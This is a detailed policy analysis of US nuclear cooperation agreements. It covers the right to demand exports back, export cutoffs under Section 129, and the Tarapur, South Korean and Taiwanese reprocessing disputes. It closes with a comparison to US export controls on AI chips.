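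The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. The agreement could make it considerably harder to divert material from a plant built with American help, and the administration's proliferation assessment describes it as "added confidence" against diversion. The Additional Protocol has a broader aim, which includes detecting undeclared nuclear work. The crown prince has publicly threatened to match an Iranian bomb, so the possibility of undeclared work in Saudi Arabia deserves at least as much attention as diversion, and the critics are right that the agreement adds little protection against it.

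#### Why it is not a fallback

The Saudi agreement supplements IAEA inspection and depends on the IAEA to operate. If IAEA inspectors left the country, the agreement's checks at covered sites would stop along with ordinary inspections, and nothing in the published descriptions of the agreement provides for Americans to replace them. The agreement's duty to consult also depends on the IAEA's presence, because it applies when inspectors have visited a site and still have a question. Any substitute for the IAEA would have to come from the Section 123 agreement.

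The IAEA's Board of Governors must also approve the safeguards agreement. In October 2026 the two governments asked the agency to take the steps needed to carry it out, and on 18 November Reuters reported that the text had gone to the board for approval.

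## The right to demand items back

If a partner ends international inspection and nothing replaces it, the United States can demand its exports back. Paragraph 4 of Section 123, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires an agreement to include this right if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device or "terminates or abrogates an agreement providing for IAEA safeguards". The United States doesn't have to use the right, even after a detonation.

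### Two triggers, and a common mistake

Paragraph 4 does not make violating a safeguards agreement a trigger, although the Carnegie Endowment's *Issues in US-India Nuclear Cooperation* includes a partner that "violates" one in its summary of the law. The two rules are easy to confuse because Section 129, the separate rule on ending exports, does cover violations. The table compares them for a partner without nuclear weapons, based on Kerr and Nikitin's account of Section 129.

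| What the partner does | Must the agreement give a right of return? | Must US exports stop, unless the President waives the rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detonates a nuclear device | Yes | Yes |
| Terminates or abrogates IAEA safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Materially violates a safeguards agreement | No | Yes |
| Materially violates its agreement with the United States | No | Yes |
| Helps another state without nuclear weapons to obtain them | No | Yes |

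Section 129 lists abrogation and material violation separately, so Congress evidently did not regard every violation as an abrogation. If inspectors caught a partner diverting plutonium, and its government apologised and let them stay, American exports would have to stop, but paragraph 4 would not entitle the United States to recover what it had already sent. If a partner left the NPT, however, its comprehensive safeguards agreement would lapse, and the United States could reasonably treat that as a termination that entitled it to demand the items back.

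Some agreements go further than the law requires. The UAE's allows a demand for return if the country builds an enrichment or reprocessing plant, and South Korea's 1972 agreement allowed one if the government turned away American inspectors. India's agreement lets either government ask for its items back once cooperation has ended, whatever the reason. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India* says that Washington could reclaim plutonium if India went against the "spirit" of the agreement. The agreement does not contain that wording, but the United States could end cooperation on that ground and then demand the plutonium back.

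### What the partner would have to return

The statutory right covers the items that the United States supplied and special nuclear material produced with them, including plutonium that the partner has already separated. India's agreement adds components and heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons. The agreement's retransfer article also covers information, but its right of return does not, presumably because nobody can hand back knowledge.

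The law does not require the right to demand items back in agreements with nuclear-weapon states or in certain military agreements. India first tested a nuclear device after the NPT's cut-off date, so it does not count as a nuclear-weapon state, and its agreement had to include the right.

### A demand under India's agreement

The text that the U.S. Department of State released in August 2007 sets out in Articles 14 and 16 how either side could recover its exports. An American demand would go roughly as follows:

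1. The United States gives India a year's written notice that it is ending the agreement, with its reasons.
2. The two governments consult. They must take into account whether the dispute arose from concern about a "changed security environment" or from similar actions by other states. An Indian test in response to a Pakistani one would fit that description. If the United States alleges a breach of safeguards, a "crucial factor" is whether the IAEA's board has found India in non-compliance.
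3. The United States can stop cooperating before the year is over if it decides that consultations cannot resolve the matter.
4. It sends India a list of the items it wants. The list must arrive on or before the day the agreement ends.
5. The governments consult again before anything leaves India, giving special consideration to keeping India's reactors running.
6. They agree on the quantities, the method of return and the compensation. The United States must pay the fair market value of the items, plus the costs that result from removing them, before they leave.
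7. Both governments satisfy themselves that the shipment will be safe and secure, including for the countries it passes through.

The State Department told Congress that the United States could give notice and stop cooperation "at once", according to *Nonproliferation Experts Analyze State Department Responses to Congressional Questions* (Squassoni, McGoldrick and Kimball, 2008). The paper says Indian officials saw the one-year notice period as a cooling-off period. The agreement's text supports the State Department, because the United States alone decides whether consultations can succeed. If India tested a nuclear device on 1 March, Washington could halt fuel deliveries that day and send India a list of the items it wants back.

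Getting the items out would take much longer. The two governments would still have to agree on a price and approve the shipment, and the agreement sets no deadline for either. It leaves disputes to negotiation and provides no arbitrator. India would break its commitment if it simply refused to agree, but it could probably dispute the valuation for years without openly refusing.

#### The cost of compensation

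Spent fuel has no obvious market value, since many owners would pay to be rid of it. The costs of removal could be a bigger problem if they include lost electricity, which the agreement leaves unclear. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year.

If replacement power cost India an extra $30 per megawatt-hour, the bill would be about $237 million a year for one reactor.

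The 2010 arrangement on reprocessing does mention electricity but commits the United States to less. If a suspension of reprocessing consent lasts more than six months, the two governments must consult about compensation for disrupted electricity generation, but the United States does not have to pay any (quoted in Chellaney, 2010, *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement*).

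#### A right that can lapse

India's agreement lists the articles that stay in force after it ends, for as long as the items remain in India. They include the articles on safeguards, peaceful use, reprocessing and retransfer, but not Article 14, which contains the right of return. If the United States let the agreement end without demanding its items back, and India tested a nuclear device a year later, Washington could still object to reprocessing but would have no right under the agreement to take the fuel back. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that no other Section 123 agreement limited the right in this way.

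### Why India's clause has so many conditions

The Bush administration had to show Congress a working right of return, because it had exempted the agreement only from the requirement for comprehensive safeguards, while Prime Minister Singh had to show parliament that India remained free to test nuclear weapons. In July 2008 he said that nothing in the agreements prevented further tests if national security warranted them, according to *Bush administration’s answers to congressional questions on the U.S.-India nuclear deal* (Chellaney, 2008). Each government could give its own account because the agreement never mentions a nuclear test.

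India also remembered the dispute over fuel for its Tarapur reactors after its 1974 nuclear test. Senator Christopher Dodd said at a September 2008 hearing that the dispute had contributed to "a generation and a half of bitterness" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Agreement for Peaceful Nuclear Cooperation with India*, 2009). The requirements to consider India's electricity supply and to pay for items removed from the country addressed that grievance.

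Critics in India and the United States drew opposite conclusions from the same article. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian professor of strategic studies, thought India had given away too much. *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (Chellaney, 2007) describes the American right as "unfettered" and the consultation clauses as "sugar-coated". The Carnegie Endowment thought the agreement aimed to limit American discretion. Chellaney's description fits the power to stop supplies quite well, but not the power to remove items.

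Dodd asked whether the article met the requirement in paragraph 4. The State Department had already told Congress that it did, in every circumstance the Atomic Energy Act required, including a nuclear test. Paragraph 4 does not mention consultation or payment, so these conditions do not contradict its wording. But a right to "require" return is much weaker if the other side must first agree on the price. Congress approved the agreement a few weeks later.

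#### The promise of fuel

Article 5.6 gives India another protection through American assurances about its fuel supply. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve for the lifetime of India's reactors. If supplies were disrupted anyway, the two countries would jointly convene friendly supplier countries to restore them. Article 14 states that the right of return is not meant to reduce India's rights under these assurances.

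This could lead to the absurd result of the United States taking its fuel back after a test and then helping India replace it. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2008) argued that the assurances covered disruptions of any cause. The State Department told Congress that they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, such as a trade war or a company's failure to deliver. John Rood, the acting under secretary for arms control, told senators that it would be inconsistent to end American supply and then encourage other countries to step in.

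Varadarajan was right that the text makes no exception for a test. But the assurance is fairly weak, since it commits the United States only to convene a meeting and pursue remedies, and the US government regarded it as a political commitment rather than a legal one.

### What could physically go back

Fresh uranium fuel is the easiest item to return. It is only mildly radioactive, it usually reached the partner by the same route it would take back, and another reactor of the same type may be able to use it. The State Department specifically mentioned fresh fuel when it told Congress about the right of return.

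At the other extreme, a power reactor's pressure vessel weighs hundreds of tonnes and becomes radioactive in use, and much of the plant is concrete poured on site. The United States could ask for pumps or spare parts, but a demand for the whole reactor would in practice be a demand to shut it down. In any case, India has bought no American reactor under its agreement.

Spent fuel can be shipped overseas, as Australia has done with shipments to France, but it must first cool, usually for years, and then needs heavily shielded casks. The United States would also need somewhere to put it. The country has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its own power reactors, and Section 131 of the Atomic Energy Act sets a separate procedure for Congress to review plans to store foreign spent fuel there. The strongest opposition to a President's demand for a partner's spent fuel could therefore come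 from within the United States.

Highly enriched uranium takes up far less space, but having nowhere to send it has still been a serious obstacle to its return. Officials told GAO in 2011 that 12,400 kg of the roughly 17,500 kg exported, or 71 percent, was not eligible for return. More than 10,000 kg of this was in fuel from "special purpose" reactors in Germany, France and Japan. The American take-back programme did not handle these types of fuel, and the United States had no approved way to store or dispose of them. Roughly another 2,000 kg, mostly in Euratom countries, was either still in use or, in the officials' view, adequately protected.

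These figures describe eligibility for a voluntary programme, not the legal right to demand material back. If a partner tested a nuclear device, the United States could be entitled to demand uranium that the programme would not accept. Officials could change the programme's rules, and had already widened them to include some other forms of uranium and plutonium. But they would have to find a place for the material before it could leave the partner country.

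### Voluntary returns

The United States has recovered a good deal of nuclear material by agreement. By the time of GAO's audit, the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which the Department of Energy set up in 2004, had removed more than 1,240 kg of American highly enriched uranium from 23 countries and Taiwan, about 7 percent of estimated exports.

The programme initially took two common types of research-reactor fuel. To qualify, other forms of material had to pose a security threat, be usable in an improvised nuclear device, be at high risk of theft by terrorists, and meet American acceptance criteria. Officials also had to conclude that there was no other way to dispose of the material.

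The department also helped research reactors switch to low-enriched fuel, so their operators no longer needed weapon-usable fuel. By December 2010 it had helped convert 72 reactors or confirmed that they had shut down, and 52 of these had used American uranium. An American offer to take away old fuel could be very attractive to an operator with no long-term place to put it.

Even so, the programme depended on the other government's cooperation. One country refused American help with security at a research reactor for nine years, until the problem was resolved by removing all of the country's highly enriched uranium. Two others would not accept security assistance until they had reached agreements with the United States on other nuclear issues. If friendly governments resisted offers of help, a government facing a hostile demand would probably resist much more.

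### No known demand

Officials from the Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department told GAO in 2011 that the United States had never exercised its right of return. Energy and State officials said the same of fallback safeguards. Kerr and Nikitin describe the right in their September 2026 primer but report no use of it.

The voluntary returns do not count as uses of the right, and neither does the American removal of material from Taiwan, which resulted from political pressure and negotiation. The lack of a formal demand is unsurprising, because no partner appears to have tested a device or ended its safeguards while an agreement containing the modern clause was in force.

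### Could an unused right still deter?

The fear of losing its American fuel and plutonium might deter a government from a nuclear test, but only if it expected Washington to demand them back. American officials gave mixed signals about this. The State Department's written answers to Congress were firm, but Nicholas Burns, who negotiated with India, had described the return of materials as "a choice" and "not automatic". Rood told senators that the United States could seek the materials if it judged that "appropriate" at the time. Washington also badly wanted India as a partner, so an Indian government could reasonably doubt that a President would demand the materials back.

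The US government would also have to believe that the demand could succeed. The items would be on the other country's territory, under its guards, and the United States could not collect them without its help. Poor American records of material abroad would also make it harder to check that everything had come back. A demand would have a better chance with a small country that regretted its decision and wanted to repair relations, but that country might well agree to return the items voluntarily.

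Much of the damage would happen without any demand for returns, because Section 129 would stop American exports after a nuclear test unless the President waived it. If a partner had little fuel in stock, the end of deliveries could shut its American-fuelled reactors within a few years, and a demand for the remaining fuel would add little. A partner with a large reserve could run its reactors without deliveries for much longer, so the threat to take the reserve would matter more. This is one reason the size of India's reserve was so contentious. India wanted enough for the lifetime of its reactors, while the Hyde Act called for a reserve in line with "reasonable" operating needs.

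Compensation reduces the threat, since India would receive the market value of whatever it gave up. Other suppliers could reduce it further by continuing to trade with India. Squassoni and colleagues wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to require all its members to end trade and take back unused fuel if India tested. The exception the group adopted on 6 September 2008 allows any member to call a meeting to consider a response, but Rood's account mentions no automatic penalty.

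Finally, the loss would have to outweigh the reasons for testing. A government that tests a nuclear weapon usually believes its security is at stake, and a shortage of reactor fuel is unlikely to change its mind. India has not tested since its agreement took effect, but this is poor evidence of deterrence because it had already pledged in 2000 to continue its moratorium. The evidence that the right is merely symbolic is also weak, because nobody has seen how a partner would respond to a demand.

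The right may be more useful after a crisis than before one. A valid demand would put the partner in breach for as long as it kept the items, which could help the United States persuade other suppliers to stop trading with it. The United States could also offer to leave the fuel where it was if the partner readmitted inspectors. This bargain would not require ships, casks or a storage site, and it is probably the most the United States could get from an unwilling government.

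## What happened when India, Taiwan and South Korea tested the rights

The United States has never formally demanded its exports back, but it has had serious disputes with partners over reprocessing. In the 1970s and 1980s it persuaded South Korea to cancel a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan to shut a research reactor. It had much less success with India, which tested a nuclear device, refused to put every facility under inspection and found other suppliers of fuel. All three governments signed their agreements before the 1978 Act, so the clauses were looser than the nine conditions the law now requires.

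### The Tarapur agreement

India's 1963 agreement covered one power station, at Tarapur near Bombay, where two General Electric reactors together produced about 380 megawatts. The text appears in the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971). The United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net 14,500 kg of uranium-235. India promised to run the reactors only on that uranium and material produced from it.

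The agreement contained early versions of the main American rights:

- **Retransfer.** India could not send anything abroad unless both governments agreed and the US Atomic Energy Commission found that the transfer fell within an American agreement with the receiving country.
- **Reprocessing.** India could reprocess the fuel in its own plants "upon a joint determination" that safeguards could be effectively applied there.
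- **Return.** If India broke its guarantees and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time, the United States could end the agreement and require the return of equipment and safeguarded nuclear material.
- **Inspection.** American personnel had full access to the station and to any Indian plant handling its fuel. The IAEA took over this work in 1971.

The reprocessing clause caused years of argument. Under the 1963 text, the two governments only had to agree on whether safeguards would work. India could therefore argue that once it had a plant that inspectors could monitor, Washington had no proper reason to object. But India could not decide alone that safeguards would work. Section 123 now requires "prior approval" and does not limit the grounds on which the United States can refuse.

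The agreement was also unclear about what would happen after it expired. India guaranteed that safeguards "shall be maintained", with no end date, but the agreement itself was to remain in force for only 30 years. The 1971 safeguards agreement was to last only as long as the 1963 agreement.

### The 1974 test

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, not from Tarapur fuel.

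During two days of Senate hearings, Senator John Glenn said that the United States had sent India a diplomatic note four years before the Indian nuclear test, telling it not to use American materials in a nuclear explosive (U.S. Senate, 1980). Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, testified that Indian officials had falsely described the device as entirely Indian, and that the State Department had at first supported the claim. Another senator, Abraham Ribicoff, complained that the United States had not protested about the heavy water.

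The definitions in the Tarapur agreement would have left room for the same dispute, because a device counted as an "atomic weapon" only if its principal purpose was to serve as a weapon, or to develop or test one. After the explosion, the United States obtained an explicit promise that India would use Tarapur fuel only for the power station's needs. It also continued to supply the fuel, although India's foreign minister later said that deliveries had begun to fall behind schedule in 1975.

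### The fight over two shipments

The 1978 Act made continued supply much harder because Section 128 prohibited most nuclear exports to a state without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards covered all its peaceful nuclear activities. India accepted safeguards at Tarapur and on other foreign-supplied material, but refused them on plants it had built itself unless every other country, including the nuclear-weapon states, did the same.

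The new rule applied to licence applications filed after 10 September 1979, and to those under which the first export "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980. Two applications to export a total of 38 tons of fuel to Tarapur dated from September 1978 and August 1979, but the fuel had not left when the NRC decided on them in May 1980. The commissioners unanimously held that the grace period was over, while the State Department argued that the grace period still protected applications filed on time. The statute's wording allows either reading, since an export that "would occur" before the deadline when the company applied might no longer do so after a long review.

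President Carter overruled the NRC on 19 June. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told the senators that India considered itself bound by the agreement only as long as the United States supplied the fuel. If Washington refused, India might reprocess the used fuel, withdraw it from safeguards and ignore the American veto over retransfer. The shipments would preserve India's obligations for "another year or two".

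Christopher also worried about the Soviet Union, which had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier and had just agreed to sell India $1.6 billion of arms. He thought Moscow might well take over supplying the fuel, and that India had moved towards opposing the invasion.

Rowen thought the administration was giving in to blackmail. The used fuel at Tarapur contained more than 1,000 kg of plutonium, which he called "a kind of hostage". That was enough for more than 160 bombs at 6 kg each, roughly the amount in the Nagasaki bomb. Rowen also pointed out that, by India's account, the plutonium would be free of all restrictions in 1993 even if the United States delivered every shipment. Ribicoff added that an earlier concession, a shipment in March 1979, had brought no progress on safeguards.

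The House voted to block the exports, but the Senate sided with Carter by 48 votes to 46 and let them proceed. Even then, India received only one of the two shipments.

The dispute showed a weakness in using fuel supply to enforce consent rights. If the United States threatened to stop the fuel, India could threaten to stop observing those rights. Rowen was probably right that further shipments would not change India's policy. Christopher's concern was also reasonable, because the United States had no way to enforce its veto inside an Indian plant.

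### France takes over

In April 1981 an Indian delegation went to Washington to ask whether the United States would keep supplying nuclear fuel. The American side could offer no hope that it would, and suggested "an amicable termination" of the agreement. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reported this to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, as recorded in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). India replied that it wanted the agreement to continue and argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963.

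The solution was to have France supply the fuel instead. A historian's abstract, *Not Much beyond "Carterpuri"*, traces this idea to late 1979, when the Carter administration was looking for a supplier that was neither American nor Soviet. In July 1982, Washington formally proposed that France take over the deliveries while the rest of the 1963 agreement remained in force.

The negotiations stalled over safeguards after the agreement's expiry in 1993. In October 1982 Rao told the upper house that France did not object to India reprocessing the fuel but now wanted some safeguards to continue past that date. He rejected this condition, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982). France nevertheless delivered its first fuel in May 1983.

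Two months later, Secretary of State George Shultz promised that the United States would provide safety-related parts for the reactors if India could not get them elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983) noted that President Reagan could ask Congress for a waiver. The 1978 Act had stopped American fuel, but American diplomats had found India a replacement. The replacement fuel preserved the agreement for another ten years but removed most of the pressure a cutoff might have created.

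### The disputed plutonium

India and the United States never resolved their disagreement over reprocessing while the agreement was in force. *Tarapur*, a legal brief from the Wisconsin Project dating from about 1984, argued that the United States could prevent India from extracting the plutonium and that American rights over it would continue after 1993. On that reading, India's announcement that it would not respect those rights was already a breach.

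The brief proposed a series of penalties. The United States would first suspend the deliveries that France was making on its behalf. If India still gave no assurances, the United States would end the agreement and demand early repayment of its development loan for Tarapur. If India did not pay, the United States would call in all its past development loans to India and suspend payments on current ones. Washington did not adopt the plan. The plan would have put much more pressure on India than the loss of fuel for one power station, but it would also have damaged the whole relationship between the two countries.

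The brief called for quick action because the threat to stop fuel would become useless in 1993. A later paper, the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, illustrated this with one batch of uranium. The uranium would reach India by 1987 or 1988, become reactor fuel by 1989, leave the reactor by 1992 and finish cooling in about 1993. Under India's interpretation, the plutonium in the spent fuel would then be legally available for bombs.

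### What survived 1993

France stopped supplying fuel when the agreement expired in October 1993. France had joined the NPT the year before and now wanted safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities, according to Business India (1993). Some Indian officials dismissed this as a ploy to make India sign the treaty too, as Down To Earth's *France stops supply of uranium* (1993) reported.

India kept the Tarapur plutonium under inspection after the expiry. It exchanged letters with the IAEA in October and December 1993, and a full safeguards agreement took effect on 1 March 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) covers all the material previously under safeguards and later generations of material produced from it. The agreement has no fixed end date and prohibits using the material for any "nuclear explosive device", including in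 a test that India called peaceful.

In practice, India accepted much of what the United States had wanted on safeguards. But the United States was not a party to the new agreement, which contains no provision on American consent. India can send material abroad once the IAEA has arranged for safeguards to apply there. The reactors are under safeguards only while they contain covered material.

In August 1994 India and the IAEA extended the agreement to fuel from another supplier state, which had insisted on safeguards, according to letters published in IAEA (1994). China supplied fuel to Tarapur in the mid-1990s, and Russia did so from 2001.

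The fate of the American claim over reprocessing is less clear. Down To Earth's *US lifts embargo* (1994) reported that the United States had "finally conceded" India's right to reprocess the fuel. Its evidence was the IAEA's approval of an Indian plan to use locally made fuel containing plutonium. This is weak evidence because the IAEA can approve safeguards for such fuel without deciding whether India needs American permission to make it. The Congressional Research Service describes the 2010 arrangement as governing the reprocessing of "U.S.-origin nuclear fuel" in two new plants. India had bought no American reactors since Tarapur, so the United States probably did not think it had conceded the point in 1994.

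### South Korea's French reprocessing plant

In 1971 President Nixon withdrew one of the two American army divisions stationed in South Korea. President Park Chung-hee doubted that the rest of the troops would stay, and he began a secret nuclear weapons programme. His government arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from a French company to obtain plutonium, and it was also negotiating with Canada for a heavy-water reactor. Most of what is publicly known about the American response comes from declassified diplomatic cables.

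India's test made American officials look more closely at such purchases. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of developing a weapon. South Korea joined the NPT that April but kept its contract for the plant.

The 1972 cooperation agreement gave the United States some legal basis for objecting. As at Tarapur, both governments had to determine that safeguards would be effective before South Korea could reprocess American fuel. The United States could therefore try to keep American fuel out of the French plant, but it could not use the clause to stop France from selling the plant or South Korea from building it. South Korea had no used American power-reactor fuel yet, because its first power reactor was still under construction. France and South Korea had also agreed to put the plant under IAEA safeguards, which would have made it harder to refuse consent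 on technical grounds.

American diplomats therefore relied on other threats. They warned that the plant would endanger both American financing for South Korea's second power reactor and wider nuclear cooperation. In late 1975 the US ambassador, Richard Sneider, told South Korean officials that they were risking their whole partnership with the United States, including the alliance that defended their country against North Korea. US officials also approached France, which was willing to let South Korea withdraw from the contract. Canada was uneasy about the plant too, and South Korea wanted the Canadian reactor. South Korea cancelled the French contract in January 1976.

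This was a clear success, but it did not end all secret work. In 1982 South Korean scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium, far too little for a weapon, from uranium they had irradiated in an American-supplied research reactor in Seoul. The experiment became public only in 2004.

### Taiwan's research reactor

Taiwan began working towards a nuclear weapon after China's first test in 1964. In 1969 it bought a Canadian research reactor of the same type as the one that later made the plutonium for India's test. It also built a small reprocessing laboratory and tried to buy a larger plant from Europe, but gave up the purchase when the United States objected. Taiwan had joined the NPT, and the IAEA was still inspecting there.

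In 1976 IAEA inspections and American intelligence raised suspicions that Taiwan was secretly preparing to reprocess fuel. The United States demanded an explanation, and in September Taiwan promised in writing not to do anything related to reprocessing. American experts who visited early the next year were not satisfied. The United States then told Taiwan to close the laboratory, give up its separated plutonium and stop running the research reactor until the two governments had agreed on its future. Taiwan complied, although the reactor later restarted.

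These demands went well beyond the rights in the cooperation agreement. The United States could claim a say over reprocessing of the fuel it supplied, but Canada had supplied the research reactor, and a promise to avoid *all* work related to reprocessing would cover material from any country. American officials made future nuclear cooperation depend on Taiwan's answer. Taiwan was building six American power reactors, which would supply about half its electricity by the mid-1980s. It also depended on the United States for its defence and had few alternatives, because most governments had stopped recognising it.

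The work resumed in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, had been giving information to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and fled to the United States in January 1988. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month. The Reagan administration quickly pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Taiwan shut the research reactor permanently and dismantled the equipment for separating plutonium. The United States removed the reactor's heavy water and arranged to take away its remaining used fuel.

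The outcome was much like what a right of return would have produced, but Taiwan had not tested a nuclear device or ended IAEA safeguards. If the United States had waited for either event, it would have acted much too late.

### Section 129 and the power to stop exports

Section 129 is now the main legal rule for ending nuclear exports after misconduct. Kerr and Nikitin list its triggers, which include nuclear tests, breaches of agreements and help for other countries' weapons programmes. Exports must also end if a state without nuclear weapons carries out activities of "direct significance" for making a nuclear explosive and does not make enough progress towards stopping them. The same applies if any country agrees to export reprocessing equipment or technology to a state without nuclear weapons, unless the transfer is part of an international agreement that the United States supports.

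The cutoff applies only after the President determines that one of these events has occurred. He can waive it if it would seriously harm non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defence and security. The waiver goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session and takes effect unless Congress adopts a joint resolution against it.

The obstacle in the Tarapur dispute was the safeguards requirement in Section 128, and Carter used a separate power to overrule the NRC on particular exports. Section 129 did not apply to India's 1974 test because its rule on states without nuclear weapons covers only acts after 10 March 1978. India's tests in May 1998 did fall within Section 129, but by then there were no American fuel deliveries to stop. When the Bush administration wanted to resume trade, the State Department told senators that both sections contained waivers but that it preferred a special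 law for India (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Questions for the Record*, 2005).

Cutting off fuel is much easier than getting exports back, and it can cause more immediate harm than withholding consent to reprocess. But the threat of a cutoff loses its value once the United States carries it out. The partner then has a strong reason to find another supplier, and it may claim, as India did, that its own promises no longer bind it. Consent rights can remain useful for as long as the material exists, provided the partner still respects them.

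### What separated success from failure

The three countries differed in several ways that could explain the results.

| | India | South Korea | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence on American reactors | One small power station | First power reactor under construction, more planned | Six power reactors planned or built |
| American military protection | None | A defence treaty and troops | A defence treaty until the end of 1979, then arms sales |
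| NPT member | No | From 1975 | From 1970 |
| Main American action | After the 1974 test | Before construction of the plant | In 1976–77 and again in 1988, before Taiwan had a weapon |
| Alternative suppliers | France, then China and Russia | France for the plant, but it let South Korea withdraw | Very few |

Dependence on American fuel cannot fully explain the different outcomes. Tarapur depended by contract on the United States for all its fuel, but India could manage without the station. South Korea had no power reactor running when it gave in, but it stood to lose much more, including its defence alliance with the United States and its future nuclear industry.

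Early detection helped the United States act in South Korea and Taiwan while there was still something to cancel or dismantle. But detection alone was not enough in India. Glenn's account shows that American officials were worried four years before the test but did not turn their warning into a threat that mattered to India.

The United States was also more willing to risk a wider quarrel with South Korea than with India. It was prepared to put its alliance with South Korea in question, partly because it expected South Korea to back down, but in 1980 it was not prepared to push India towards the Soviet Union. The same choices determined whether each country had another seller, since the United States worked to undo France's sale to South Korea but recruited France to supply India.

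Three cases are too few to separate these causes reliably. Military protection was probably the most important, because the United States could threaten to withdraw it and no other reactor supplier could replace it. But South Korea and Taiwan wanted nuclear weapons partly because they feared losing that protection, so the threat could also have strengthened the case for a bomb.

The clauses alone did not stop either programme. In both places, the most important equipment came from other countries, and the United States asked for much more than its agreements entitled it to. The agreements still helped, because they gave American officials a reason to ask questions and a supply relationship they could threaten to end.

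India offers better evidence that a clause can restrain a government. It had no American protection to lose and believed that it was entitled to reprocess the Tarapur fuel. Yet Christopher testified in 1980 that India had not done so and that, as far as Washington knew, it had met all its other obligations under the agreement. Rao later told parliament that he wanted to exhaust other possibilities before facing the consequences of ending the agreement unilaterally. But India gave up fairly little by not reprocessing the fuel, because it could make plutonium in reactors that the agreement did not cover.

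### Does a smaller American market share matter?

American companies dominated the reactor market when these disputes began, but they now build few reactors abroad. Some argue that the United States has therefore lost much of its influence over partners' nuclear choices. Varnum explains in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation* that many conditions apply only to items the United States has transferred, so they have little effect without active trade. Countries can also buy elsewhere, so on this view stricter terms would leave the United States with fewer partners and less say over enrichment and reprocessing.

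Many reformers reply, according to Varnum, that governments want an agreement for more than the reactors, and that American approval and good relations with Washington would keep demand strong. Jodi Lieberman, whom Varnum cites, notes that officials also worried that the 1978 Act would drive partners away, but the United States went on to conclude or renegotiate agreements with many countries. That precedent gives the reformers some support, but it is limited because American suppliers had a much stronger position then.

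Turkey, Varnum's own example, improved its export controls before its agreement took effect in 2008, and the prospect of cooperation seems to have encouraged this. But her interviews convinced her that Turkey would have refused to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Without a dominant nuclear industry, the United States could therefore still obtain some useful changes, but probably not the most demanding one.

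Nephew (2020), in *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements*, thinks non-proliferation policy makes exports harder but does not blame it for the industry's decline. He also points out that many new reactors use American technology even when foreign companies build them. Others argue that rival exporters' financing matters far more than the strictness of American terms.

The three disputes partly support both sides. South Korea and Taiwan yielded to a combination of pressures, and the United States could still use its military and financial ties even if it sold no reactors. Without those sales, though, its consent rights would gradually cover less of the world's nuclear material. Nephew proposes a sanctions regime for countries that pursue enrichment or reprocessing after signing an agreement. Such sanctions could apply no matter who supplied the reactor, but Washington would still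 have to be willing to impose them on a government whose help it wanted, which it was unwilling to do with India in 1980.

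## What US rules already require of buyers of AI chips

The United States also keeps some control over AI accelerators after they leave the country, but it does so through its own export law, without first negotiating an agreement with the buyer's government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises it to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS, part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

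These regulations place duties mainly on companies and individuals, whereas a Section 123 agreement binds a government that has accepted its terms.

### How the rules follow a chip abroad

Suppose a German company buys Nvidia accelerators for a data centre in Frankfurt. The sale normally needs no licence, because Germany is a close ally. If the company later sells the chips to a buyer in Saudi Arabia, it needs a re-export licence from BIS, even though neither party is American. It would normally need no licence to sell them to a Japanese company. Nuclear retransfer consent covers more destinations, since a partner needs it for a transfer to any foreign country.

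The regulations also cover a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. A chip can therefore need a new licence even if it is not moved.

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings them under US law. It covers certain foreign-made items that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is. The *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) includes a version of the rule for advanced computing. BIS kept that version's worldwide reach when it revised its chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

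The closest nuclear parallel is the rule on sensitive nuclear technology, which covers a plant that a partner builds with American know-how. Nuclear agreements also cover the plutonium that a reactor produces, but no current chip rule treats an AI model as a product of the chips used to train it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) briefly adopted such a rule. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of certain advanced closed models, including some trained abroad on chips covered by US law. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, and formally rescinded it, along with the control on model weights, in November 2026.

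#### Licence conditions and later holders

A licence can carry its own conditions, such as a named site, a ban on resale or regular reports. The exporter must pass these on in writing to the companies they apply to.

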